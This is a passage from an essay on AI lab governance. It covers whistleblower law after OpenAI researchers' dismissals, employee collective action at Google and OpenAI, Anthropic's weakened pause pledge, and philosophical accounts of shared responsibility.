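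A model's design is an especially valuable secret because a rival could copy it without repeating the research. Secrecy can also serve safety, because leaking a design that makes models more powerful and harder to monitor could start the race that Balesni was trying to prevent. Anthropic makes the same exception in its October agreement with METR, which encourages staff to share information but excludes model architectures. A manager reviewing a suspected leak also has some reason to worry about messages that delete themselves. Korbak calls these a basic security practice, which is fair because they protect a secret from anyone who later steals the phone, but they also prevent an innocent employee from proving what she wrote.

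Secrecy therefore conflicts with the first of the four conditions. If engineers at OpenAI could see only their own projects, a spy would learn less, but employees would also be less likely to notice dangers in other projects. The company could reduce this conflict by giving a small group of safety staff wide access under strict rules, but their freedom to object would then matter even more.

### The exit agreements of 2024

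OpenAI once used exit agreements that prevented people from expressing opinions even when they revealed no confidential facts. The need to protect technology cannot justify such agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign one in 2024, risking shares that *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values at nearly $2 million.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to commit not to forbid or punish criticism about risks, and to provide an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies to commit to supporting a culture of open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets, and not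 to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

OpenAI had already largely met the first demand when it gave up the exit agreements in May. It later published a policy on raising concerns and opened a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. The fourth demand is much harder for any company to accept, because it lets an employee decide when the other methods have failed.

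In 2026, Wang, Korbak and Balesni published their criticism within about a week of losing their jobs. Under the old terms, this could have cost them their vested shares. But the reforms mostly protected people who had left. Employees who want to stay still have to worry about losing their salary, unvested shares and access to the work.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws differ in whom they protect, what the report must be about and who may receive it. The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private-sector employees. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Other federal laws protect reports of particular offences, such as fraud at listed companies. Sayidali and colleagues explain that most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, with New York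 as an exception. An engineer who warns that a legal product could kill people may therefore have no protection.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap for frontier labs. It protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as too high. However, the law also protects these employees when they report violations of SB 53 itself. Because large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, an employee can report a breach of that framework without claiming that the breach creates a catastrophic risk.

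SB 53 also addresses unanswered warnings. It requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting process, to send the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and to give officers and directors quarterly updates. Directors who receive these updates would find it harder to claim later that nobody had told them.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would go further than California's law. It would cover security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and substantial and specific dangers from AI, even if those dangers fall below California's catastrophic threshold. According to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, employees could report concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer, and anyone who suffered retaliation could get their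 job back with double back pay.

| Law | Who has protection | What the report must concern | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary California law | Employees generally | A suspected breach of the law | Government, or someone in the company with authority to act |
| SB 53 | Frontier lab staff who assess or manage serious risks | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone in the company with authority to act |
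| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | A security weakness, a violation of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger | Congress, the Justice Department, or the employer |

Congress has not passed the bill. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September, but that it was still pending in early November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the defence bill had stalled in the Senate after a vote to begin debate failed in July. If neither passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will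 have to reintroduce the protections. The Democrats who won both chambers in November seem eager to investigate technology companies, but their plans for AI laws are still unclear.

### Whether the law would have covered the three

OpenAI's explanations to Korbak and Balesni concerned their contact with outside organisations, which neither current California law nor the federal bill would protect. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who says he knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. A law that let staff hand secrets to any group that described itself as concerned with safety would make leaks very hard to stop. But OpenAI had invited METR to investigate, and legislators could write a narrower rule to protect employees who answer questions from an evaluator their company has engaged.

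The researchers would have a better case if OpenAI fired them for what they said inside the company. Balesni and Korbak probably had the kind of job that SB 53 covers, and Balesni discussed monitoring with people who could act on his concerns. A court would still have to decide whether a warning about a whole type of model design was specific enough, and whether the danger was catastrophic. Balesni had written publicly that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill everyone, so he could at least argue that he believed the danger was catastrophic. Wang's case seems weaker on the published facts, because her best-known contribution was a petition, which expresses an opinion rather than reporting a particular danger.

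If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, SB 53 requires the company to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. OpenAI would presumably rely on its leak inquiry to prove this. The rule matters because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

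So the law might have protected the researchers' arguments with their managers, but almost certainly not their conversations with Greenblatt. The federal bill would have changed this very little. Its lower threshold would have helped protect the internal warnings, but its list of recipients still leaves out private evaluators.

### Who exposes corporate wrongdoing

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17 percent of them to light, more than the Securities and Exchange Commission (7 percent) or auditors (10 percent), whose formal job was to detect fraud. Journalists and industry regulators were also important in exposing the frauds.

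In 82 percent of the cases in which the employee was named, that person claimed to have been fired, to have quit under pressure or to have had their duties significantly changed after speaking up. These are the employees' own accounts, and those who stayed anonymous may have fared better. Still, the figure makes the fears at OpenAI look realistic.

The sample is also limited to frauds that somebody exposed. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same researchers estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. Employees who kept quiet, or whom managers ignored, are mostly missing from the earlier figures.

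Conditions at work affect how many people report problems. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found in 2021 that employees filed more complaints about workplace safety when their state paid more generous unemployment benefits, presumably because losing a job was less frightening. In a 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American companies, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that companies whose employees used the reporting system more faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. The reporting system may not be the cause, since well-run companies may attract more reports. Still, a lab should not assume it has few problems because it receives few complaints.

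Financial rewards also seem to encourage people to speak up. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, which makes the law especially useful in health care. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in that industry, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act includes no such reward. One would be hard to design because preventing an AI accident recovers no money to share, and the employee may never be able to prove that the accident would have happened.

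## Staff acting together: Google in 2018 and OpenAI in 2023

Employees who act together may succeed where a lone objector fails, because a company can dismiss one critic far more easily than several thousand. In 2018, Google employees opposed their management and got the company to give up a military contract. In November 2023, OpenAI employees defended their management against the board and helped to overturn its decision to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman.

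### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone video. Google joined in September 2017, but most of its employees learned of the work only in early 2018. The company said the software was for "non-offensive" uses and only flagged images for human analysts. Objectors replied that better analysis of drone footage would also help the military choose targets.

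Their petition asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. About 4,000 people signed, and about a dozen resigned. Some engineers had more direct power. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine of them had refused to build an "air gap", which physically isolates sensitive data. Google needed the air gap to compete for secret government work.

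On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. She had put its value at $9 million, although leaked emails showed that colleagues hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. A week later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not develop weapons, or surveillance that violated international norms, but would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. This was less than the petitioners had asked for, since an army's logistics software also serves warfare.

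That October Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the necessary certifications and was not the favourite to win. Maven continued, and the data company Palantir reportedly took over Google's part, so the protest changed what Google did much more than it limited what the Pentagon could buy.

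### The end of the pledge, and the protests of 2026

Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, justified the change in a joint blog post by citing global competition for AI leadership. Managers had written the principles and could rewrite them without asking the staff.

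Google had already become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. Breese (2026) notes in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the 2021 contract barred both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Google could let its Maven contract lapse when staff objected, but stopping Nimbus would mean breaking a contract.

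The protests of 2026 mostly failed. In February, more than 900 Google employees publicly urged the company to support Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 April, more than 600 asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. Over 20 of them were directors or vice presidents, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026). The employees argued that if Google's models ran on secret networks, the models could be used harmfully without the company's knowledge.

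Google signed a classified agreement the same day. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the agreement allows use for "any lawful government purpose". Under the agreement, the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without suitable human supervision, but Google has no veto over lawful government operations. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says that wording such as "not intended for" makes these uses unwelcome but not a breach of contract.

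Some staff then left. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) describes a director's departure in June. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had worked on making the electricity grid more efficient, resigned in October over military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). A BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) found several others who had resigned or were about to. There is no sign that Google reconsidered the agreement. But Breese credits Liguori with helping to force Google to back down over gagging former staff, a demand that was much easier to meet.

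### The board's duty and its case against Altman

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and in 2019 added a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. The non-profit's board controlled both. Its directors had a legal duty to put the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity ahead of investors' profits.

The board had six members in November 2023, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. These four had a majority and could dismiss Altman as chief executive without anyone else's consent.

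Toner gave her reasons on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that Altman had made the board's work difficult for years by withholding information and sometimes lying. For example, she said the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives a more serious example, in which Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

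Senior employees had complained as well. Zeff's (2024) *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'* reports that two executives told the board in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman. thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation, says that Sutskever assembled 70 pages of internal messages as evidence against Altman and Brockman. In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, Toner says that the directors were not getting the information they needed to check that the company was doing the right thing, and that they could not do that job without trust in the chief executive.

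### Five days in November

The four directors voted on 16 November to remove Altman and told him on a video call the next day. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned that evening, as Fortune (2023) reported.

Murati soon tried to bring Altman back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, an outsider. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, publicly offered to hire Altman and anyone who left with him. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says that more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article based on Karen Hao's book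 about OpenAI, says that Murati's signature was the first. Sutskever also signed, although he had delivered the news of Altman's dismissal.

By the night of 21 November the directors had agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and only D'Angelo stayed.

### Why formal power was not enough

The directors could replace Altman as chief executive, but they could not make staff work for his successor, and OpenAI could not keep functioning without its researchers. If nearly everyone went to Microsoft, the non-profit would control a company with hardly any staff, while Altman did much the same work for an employer with no duty to OpenAI's mission.

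An OpenAI lawyer pressed the directors by warning them that the company could collapse. Toner answered that a collapse could be "consistent with the mission", and she regarded the warning as intimidation, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. She was right about the directors' duty, because a charity may have to give up a profitable business that defeats its purpose. But if OpenAI had collapsed, the same people would probably have built the same technology elsewhere, which would have done little for the mission.

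Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. On the TED AI Show, Toner mentioned the sale as one reason people wanted him back, along with affection for their colleagues and fear of losing the company. She also said that staff had heard of only two possibilities, his immediate return or OpenAI's destruction, and that some were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against others.

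Employees' expectations about what their colleagues would do could have been enough to produce the result. An employee who privately agreed with the board had little reason to stay at OpenAI if she thought everyone else would leave, and her signature gave her colleagues another reason to expect an exodus. Some employees later told Business Insider that they had never wanted to work for Microsoft, so part of the threat may have been a bluff. But the directors could hardly test it without risking the whole company.

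The board's silence made matters worse. Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had sometimes deceived her, yet she wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Toner testified that Murati had been watching to see which side would prevail without realising that her own choice would decide it. That seems fair, since an interim chief executive who explained her own doubts might have divided the staff. The directors had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to mobilise support if he heard of it. Secrecy allowed them to hold the vote but left them with no allies ready when they needed support.

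### The review and the new structure

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm criticised the directors for acting hastily, without holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

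Those words do not fully clear Altman, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing he did requires it to. The summary attributes the dispute to trust, as Toner does, but does not settle whether her examples are accurate. One of those examples concerned safety approvals, so trust and safety cannot be as separate as the summary implies. The review's independence was also limited, because the directors who oversaw it had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back.

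Sworn evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring later supported parts of the old board's case. Sutskever testified that he had spent months collecting evidence (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). When asked in court about the former directors' accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked to see specific testimony or said he was unaware of them. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it was not deciding whether the board should have dismissed Altman.

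In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about losing control of AI, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 (凤凰网, *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重*, 2026). The foundation has considerable formal power, but a future board that used it against a popular chief executive could face the same threat from employees, whose shares are now worth far more. By May 2024 Toner and McCauley had concluded that corporate self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit (Channel Futures, *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, 2024).

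### Held: blame for failing to organise

The employees of Google and OpenAI were unorganised groups before their petitions. Many of the strongest arguments for blaming groups apply only to organisations, but Virginia Held argued in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) that an unorganised group can sometimes be to blame.

In one of Held's examples, strangers are in a subway car when one passenger begins to strangle another. The others could easily stop him together at little risk, but they do nothing. She thinks the others are to blame as a group, because any reasonable person would see what they should do and that it would probably turn out well.

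In Held's other example, passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building. They disagree about how to free him, and he dies. Held does not blame them for failing to use the right method, since it was not obvious. But it was obvious that they had to act together, so they can be to blame for not forming a group that could choose a method.

Critics object that only something capable of acting can be guilty of an omission. The passengers were not yet a group that could act, so on this view they did not fail as a group to do anything, in the morally relevant sense, just as three strangers in different cities do not jointly fail to lift a piano. If a duty must belong to somebody able to carry it out, a collection of strangers seems unable to have one.

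Stephanie Collins accepted much of this objection in 2013 and moved the duty to individuals. She argued that each passenger should take steps towards forming a group that can act, for example by calling out to the others. Frank Hindriks defended a similar "duty to join forces" in 2019, under which people who cannot prevent a harm alone should show that they are willing to help and encourage others to do the same. Anne Schwenkenbecher stayed closer to Held in *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), arguing that several people can hold an obligation jointly without being a group agent, provided each has reason to think about what "we" can do.

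Collins and Hindriks give the more useful account for a workplace because an employee can tell whether she has done her part. They also avoid blaming someone who called for help and got no answer. But Held is still partly right, since what each person ought to do makes sense only in light of what they could all do together.

### Colleagues who each object in private

Suppose twelve engineers at a frontier lab think the tests of a new model are not thorough enough. Over two months, each raises the concern privately with the same manager and is reassured. Although all twelve have spoken up, the manager has never had to answer them as a group.

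It may not be obvious to a reasonable person that the lab should delay the release, so the engineers are more like the passers-by than the subway passengers. Held could still blame them for failing to compare their concerns and decide what to ask for, but only if they had some reason to suspect that the others agreed. The *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* survey found that computing students greatly underestimated how many people shared their concerns, and a similar mistake could excuse the engineers until one of them asked the others.

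Whoever asks first takes the greatest risk, and much can depend on that person. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a model in which people join an action once enough others have joined. Suppose the first of the twelve engineers would sign a protest alone, the second would sign after one other person, the third after two, and so on. All twelve would sign. But if the second engineer were slightly more cautious and waited for two names, the protest would stop at one signature. The engineers' opinions would have barely changed, so a failed petition is weak evidence that few people cared.

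A conditional petition can solve this problem. If the organiser promises to keep every name secret until ten people have signed, the first ten engineers can all sign safely, because each needs at most nine companions. The other two will then join. Setting up such a petition takes far less courage than signing first in public, so it is more reasonable to blame someone who could have set one up and did not. That blame is less reasonable if the company punishes employees for comparing their concerns.

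Staff can organise well for a cause that is wrong. OpenAI's staff organised well in about three days, but with little information and only one proposal to consider. In Held's example, the passers-by needed a group that could weigh different methods, which is hard to do through a letter that people can only sign or refuse. The July 2026 letter on slowing AI development extended this kind of action across rival companies.

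### What gave staff leverage

The table compares three attempts. The percentages are approximate and, for Google, use the headcount of its parent company, Alphabet.

| Case | Share of staff who signed | Cost of giving in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | 5% | A small contract and the hope of larger ones | Google let the contract lapse and made the pledge |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Over 90% | The board's authority, but nothing for investors | Altman returned |
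| Google, 2026 | 0.3% | Classified work that rivals were also accepting | Google signed the agreement |

The 2018 protest succeeded with only a small minority of staff because Maven was worth little to Google and the company badly needed AI engineers, who could easily find other jobs. The nine engineers also controlled something Google needed for its next bids. By 2026, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). If Google had refused, it would have lost business while denying the military very little.

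OpenAI's employees were hard to replace, could move together to another employer, and wanted the same result as Microsoft and the other investors. They would probably have had less power against management. When some of them objected to Pentagon contracts in 2026, Altman told them they "don't get to weigh in" on particular military operations (The Decoder, *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*).

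### Conscience and financial interest

An outsider cannot tell from the OpenAI letter who signed out of loyalty to the mission and who signed to protect the share sale, because both were reasons to sign. Suppose half the staff cared mostly about the mission and half mostly about money, and that 85 percent of the mission group and 95 percent of the money group would sign. Learning that someone signed would then raise the chance that she cared mostly about money only slightly, from 50 to 53 percent.

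Acts that require a sacrifice are more informative. If 5 percent of the first half would resign and give up valuable shares on principle, but only 0.5 percent of the second half would do so for some other reason, a person who does it has a 91 percent chance of belonging to the first half. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic was therefore better evidence of sincerity than a signature. Signing Google's 2018 petition falls in between, since the signers gained nothing but risked fairly little.

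Many people at OpenAI surely had both motives. Murati said she acted because the company might fall apart, which would have hurt both its mission and its shareholders. An employee may not know which motive weighed more with her. The harder the motives are to separate, the less sense it makes to rely on staff with large stakes in the company to guard its mission.

### Why Google's gains did not last

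Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months and probably kept the company out of some military work. But the petitioners had won only a statement of policy, which managers could change without consulting them. They had organised around one contract, and once Google gave it up, they had less reason to stay organised. Keeping the pledge also became more expensive as other AI companies took military work. IBTimes UK puts the Pentagon's AI budget for the fiscal year at $13.4 billion, more than a thousand times the $9 million that Greene gave for Maven.

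A lasting organisation could have watched for such a change and objected before Google announced it. In 2025, about 300 of DeepMind's London staff reportedly sought to join a trade union, partly because of the company's military contracts. A union would give them a procedure for making decisions and people whose job is to carry them out, though Google could still refuse their requests.

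## Anthropic's pledge to pause: good intentions under competition

Google dropped its pledge on weapons as other AI companies took military work. A year later, in February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. This promise mattered more to Anthropic's reputation than the weapons pledge did to Google's, but Anthropic also cited competition. Its founders say they wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully, so the case is a test of how good motives fare under competition.

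### The promise before and after

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that version required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptably low.

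Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are demanding. For example, the developer of a model that could greatly speed up AI research should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees could not use it to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

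The company still promises to delay a highly capable model (roughly, one that could squeeze two years of AI progress into one) in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless.

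| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | No training or deployment | A promise to delay only in the two situations above |
| Relevance of competitors | None, by Anthropic's later account | Their position and conduct determine whether the promise applies |
| Safeguards for future models | Specific controls for each level of danger | A strong argument for safety, with no fixed list of controls |
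| Other new duties | | Public safety goals, and a risk report every three to six months |

The risk reports are a real addition, and Anthropic aims to have independent experts review them. The safety goals are weaker than the old pledge, because Anthropic calls them public goals that it will grade itself on, rather than "hard commitments". Anthropic's July 2026 version still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

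### Whether one company's pause would backfire

Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would do better if all cooperated but each does badly by cooperating alone. It argued that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

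Suppose, for illustration, that two labs each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of each other. The combined risk is 19 percent. If one lab pauses, the risk falls to 10 percent, so the pause makes the world less safe only if it pushes the other lab's risk above 19 percent. If the more careful lab's own risk is only 2 percent, the combined risk is 11.8 percent, and its pause does harm if the other lab's risk rises from 10 percent to more than 11.8 percent. That could easily happen if the other lab had been copying the careful lab's safety methods.

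So the argument is a good one for a lab that is much safer than its rivals. But the old pledge required Anthropic to pause only when it could not keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, which is when it would have had the least reason to consider itself the safe lab. It might still have been safer than its rivals, but it would have needed evidence for that, and under the old pledge it did not have to judge its own case under pressure.

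In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the think tank GovAI, call the revision the most significant so far. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one critic called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The critic said that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on other companies, it could have written that in the first place.

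Anthropic answers that it always intended the policy to be a living document. This is true but only a partial defence. A man who promises his neighbour to keep a dangerous dog chained cannot cancel the promise because other people's dogs are loose; only the neighbour can release him from it. Anthropic made its promise to the public, which had no way to grant or refuse a release. In the company's favour, it changed the text openly and before the promise required any significant sacrifice, which is better than keeping the text and ignoring it later.

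### Two labs that each mean well

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows why decent people might drop such a promise. Two labs each choose whether to be careful or to race, and each gets a private benefit in money and standing.

| | The rival is careful | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab is careful** | 3 for the lab, 3 for the rival | 0 for the lab, 4 for the rival |
| **The lab races** | 4 for the lab, 0 for the rival | 1 for the lab, 1 for the rival |

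A selfish lab races whatever its rival does, because racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Two selfish labs therefore get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the labs have better motives, and each adds the other's benefit, multiplied by a weight *w*, to its own. At *w* = 0 a lab is selfish, and at *w* = 1 it cares about the other as much as itself. If the other lab is careful, being careful is worth 3 + 3*w* and racing is worth 4, so being careful is better once *w* exceeds 1/3. If the other lab races, being careful is worth 4*w* and racing is worth 1 + *w*, which gives the same threshold. So if each lab cares about the other more than a third as much as it cares about itself, both will be careful, whatever each expects the other to do.

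This no longer holds if each lab also thinks the world gains an amount *s* when that lab leads and loses *s* when its rival leads, and gives that gain or loss the same weight *w*. Nobody leads when both labs make the same choice. Racing against a careful rival is now worth 4 + *ws*, because the lab takes the lead. Being careful against a racing rival is worth only 4*w* − *ws*, because the rival takes it. Whether the rival races or is careful, care is the better choice only if *w*(3 − *s*) is greater than 1.

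| How much the world gains if one's own lab leads (*s*) | Weight on others needed for care (*w*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 1/3 |
| 1 | More than 1/2 |
| 2 | More than 1 |
| 3 or higher | No weight is enough |

The advantage of racing over care is 1 + *w*(*s* − 3), where *w* is how much a lab cares about everyone else relative to itself. At *s* = 2, a lab will be careful only if it cares about everyone else more than about itself. When *s* is above 3, caring more about others makes a lab prefer racing more strongly. If *s* is 4, for example, a selfish lab prefers racing by 1, and a lab that cares about others as much as itself prefers it by 2.

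People at Anthropic seem to hold something like this belief, judging by what Jacob Coxon said when he resigned. If two labs both believe this, at most one of them is right. A lab that wants to know whether it is racing for good reasons should examine its estimate of *s* more closely than its own sincerity.

The game also explains how a lab can race and still sincerely ask for a law to stop everyone from racing, which may seem hypocritical. When both labs are careful, neither leads, so the value of leading doesn't affect their payoffs, and each lab prefers that outcome to a race between them, however high its *s*.

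### Making care pay

The game leaves out that real labs choose repeatedly and can influence one another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, builds his case for the company on this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company attracts staff and customers and others copy it to compete. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that after a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

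In the game, this means adding a bonus for care. A selfish lab needs a bonus of more than 1, but a lab with *w* = 1 and *s* = 4 needs more than 2, so the most convinced lab is the hardest to win over this way. Amodei's evidence is also anecdotal, and he admits the method works best for the leading company, whose lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running both races at once, and that this is a poor trade-off if its best practices are still inadequate.

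### Young: responsibility without a culprit

The labs may be caught in a bad structure, but the political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that people in such structures can still be responsible for the result. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she tells the story of Sandy, a single mother whose landlord is selling her building. Sandy finds another flat within reach of work, but she can't pay the deposit of three months' rent and faces homelessness. The old landlord, the letting agent and the new landlord all treat her lawfully and with normal courtesy. Young calls her situation a structural injustice because it results from many people pursuing their own aims under accepted rules.

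Ordinary blame works badly here because each person has an excuse. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eva Buddeberg lists the excuses Young described in her work on sweatshops. People say they did not know, they were working for someone else, or competition left them no choice. Young's "social connection model" adds a second kind of responsibility that these excuses do not remove, a forward-looking duty to change the process, shared by everyone who takes part in it. People can usually carry out this duty only by acting together.

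Buddeberg applies the model first to the people who label data for AI companies, often in East Africa and South-East Asia. Many work for very low pay on short contracts under constant surveillance, like the garment workers in Young's example. The companies share responsibility for this with governments and with users, few of whom know how much human labour the products require. The workers share it too, because they have the strongest reason to seek change and know the conditions best. Buddeberg adds that the duty does not depend mainly on the chance of success.

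She also points out that it is much harder for people who use AI to avoid it than for people who buy cheap clothes to buy fewer of them. So refusing to buy is rarely enough, and she puts more weight on public argument about the rules, including whether they are just.

She writes mostly about exploitation rather than the race between labs, but in a footnote she compares military AI with the nuclear arms race, because each side seems to have to develop the technology in case the other uses it. Young's account extends naturally to a race between labs. Investors reward speed, customers switch to the newest model, and engineers move to whichever company is winning. These people can put a cautious lab at a disadvantage without wanting a catastrophe or even doing anything unusual.

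Virginia Held blamed passengers who failed to organise when someone was strangling a man in front of them. Young asks less of each person, but of far more people. But the duty she describes is vague, since it is hard to know when a customer who uses a chatbot for recipes has done enough about the race to build superintelligence.

### Whether the account excuses the powerful

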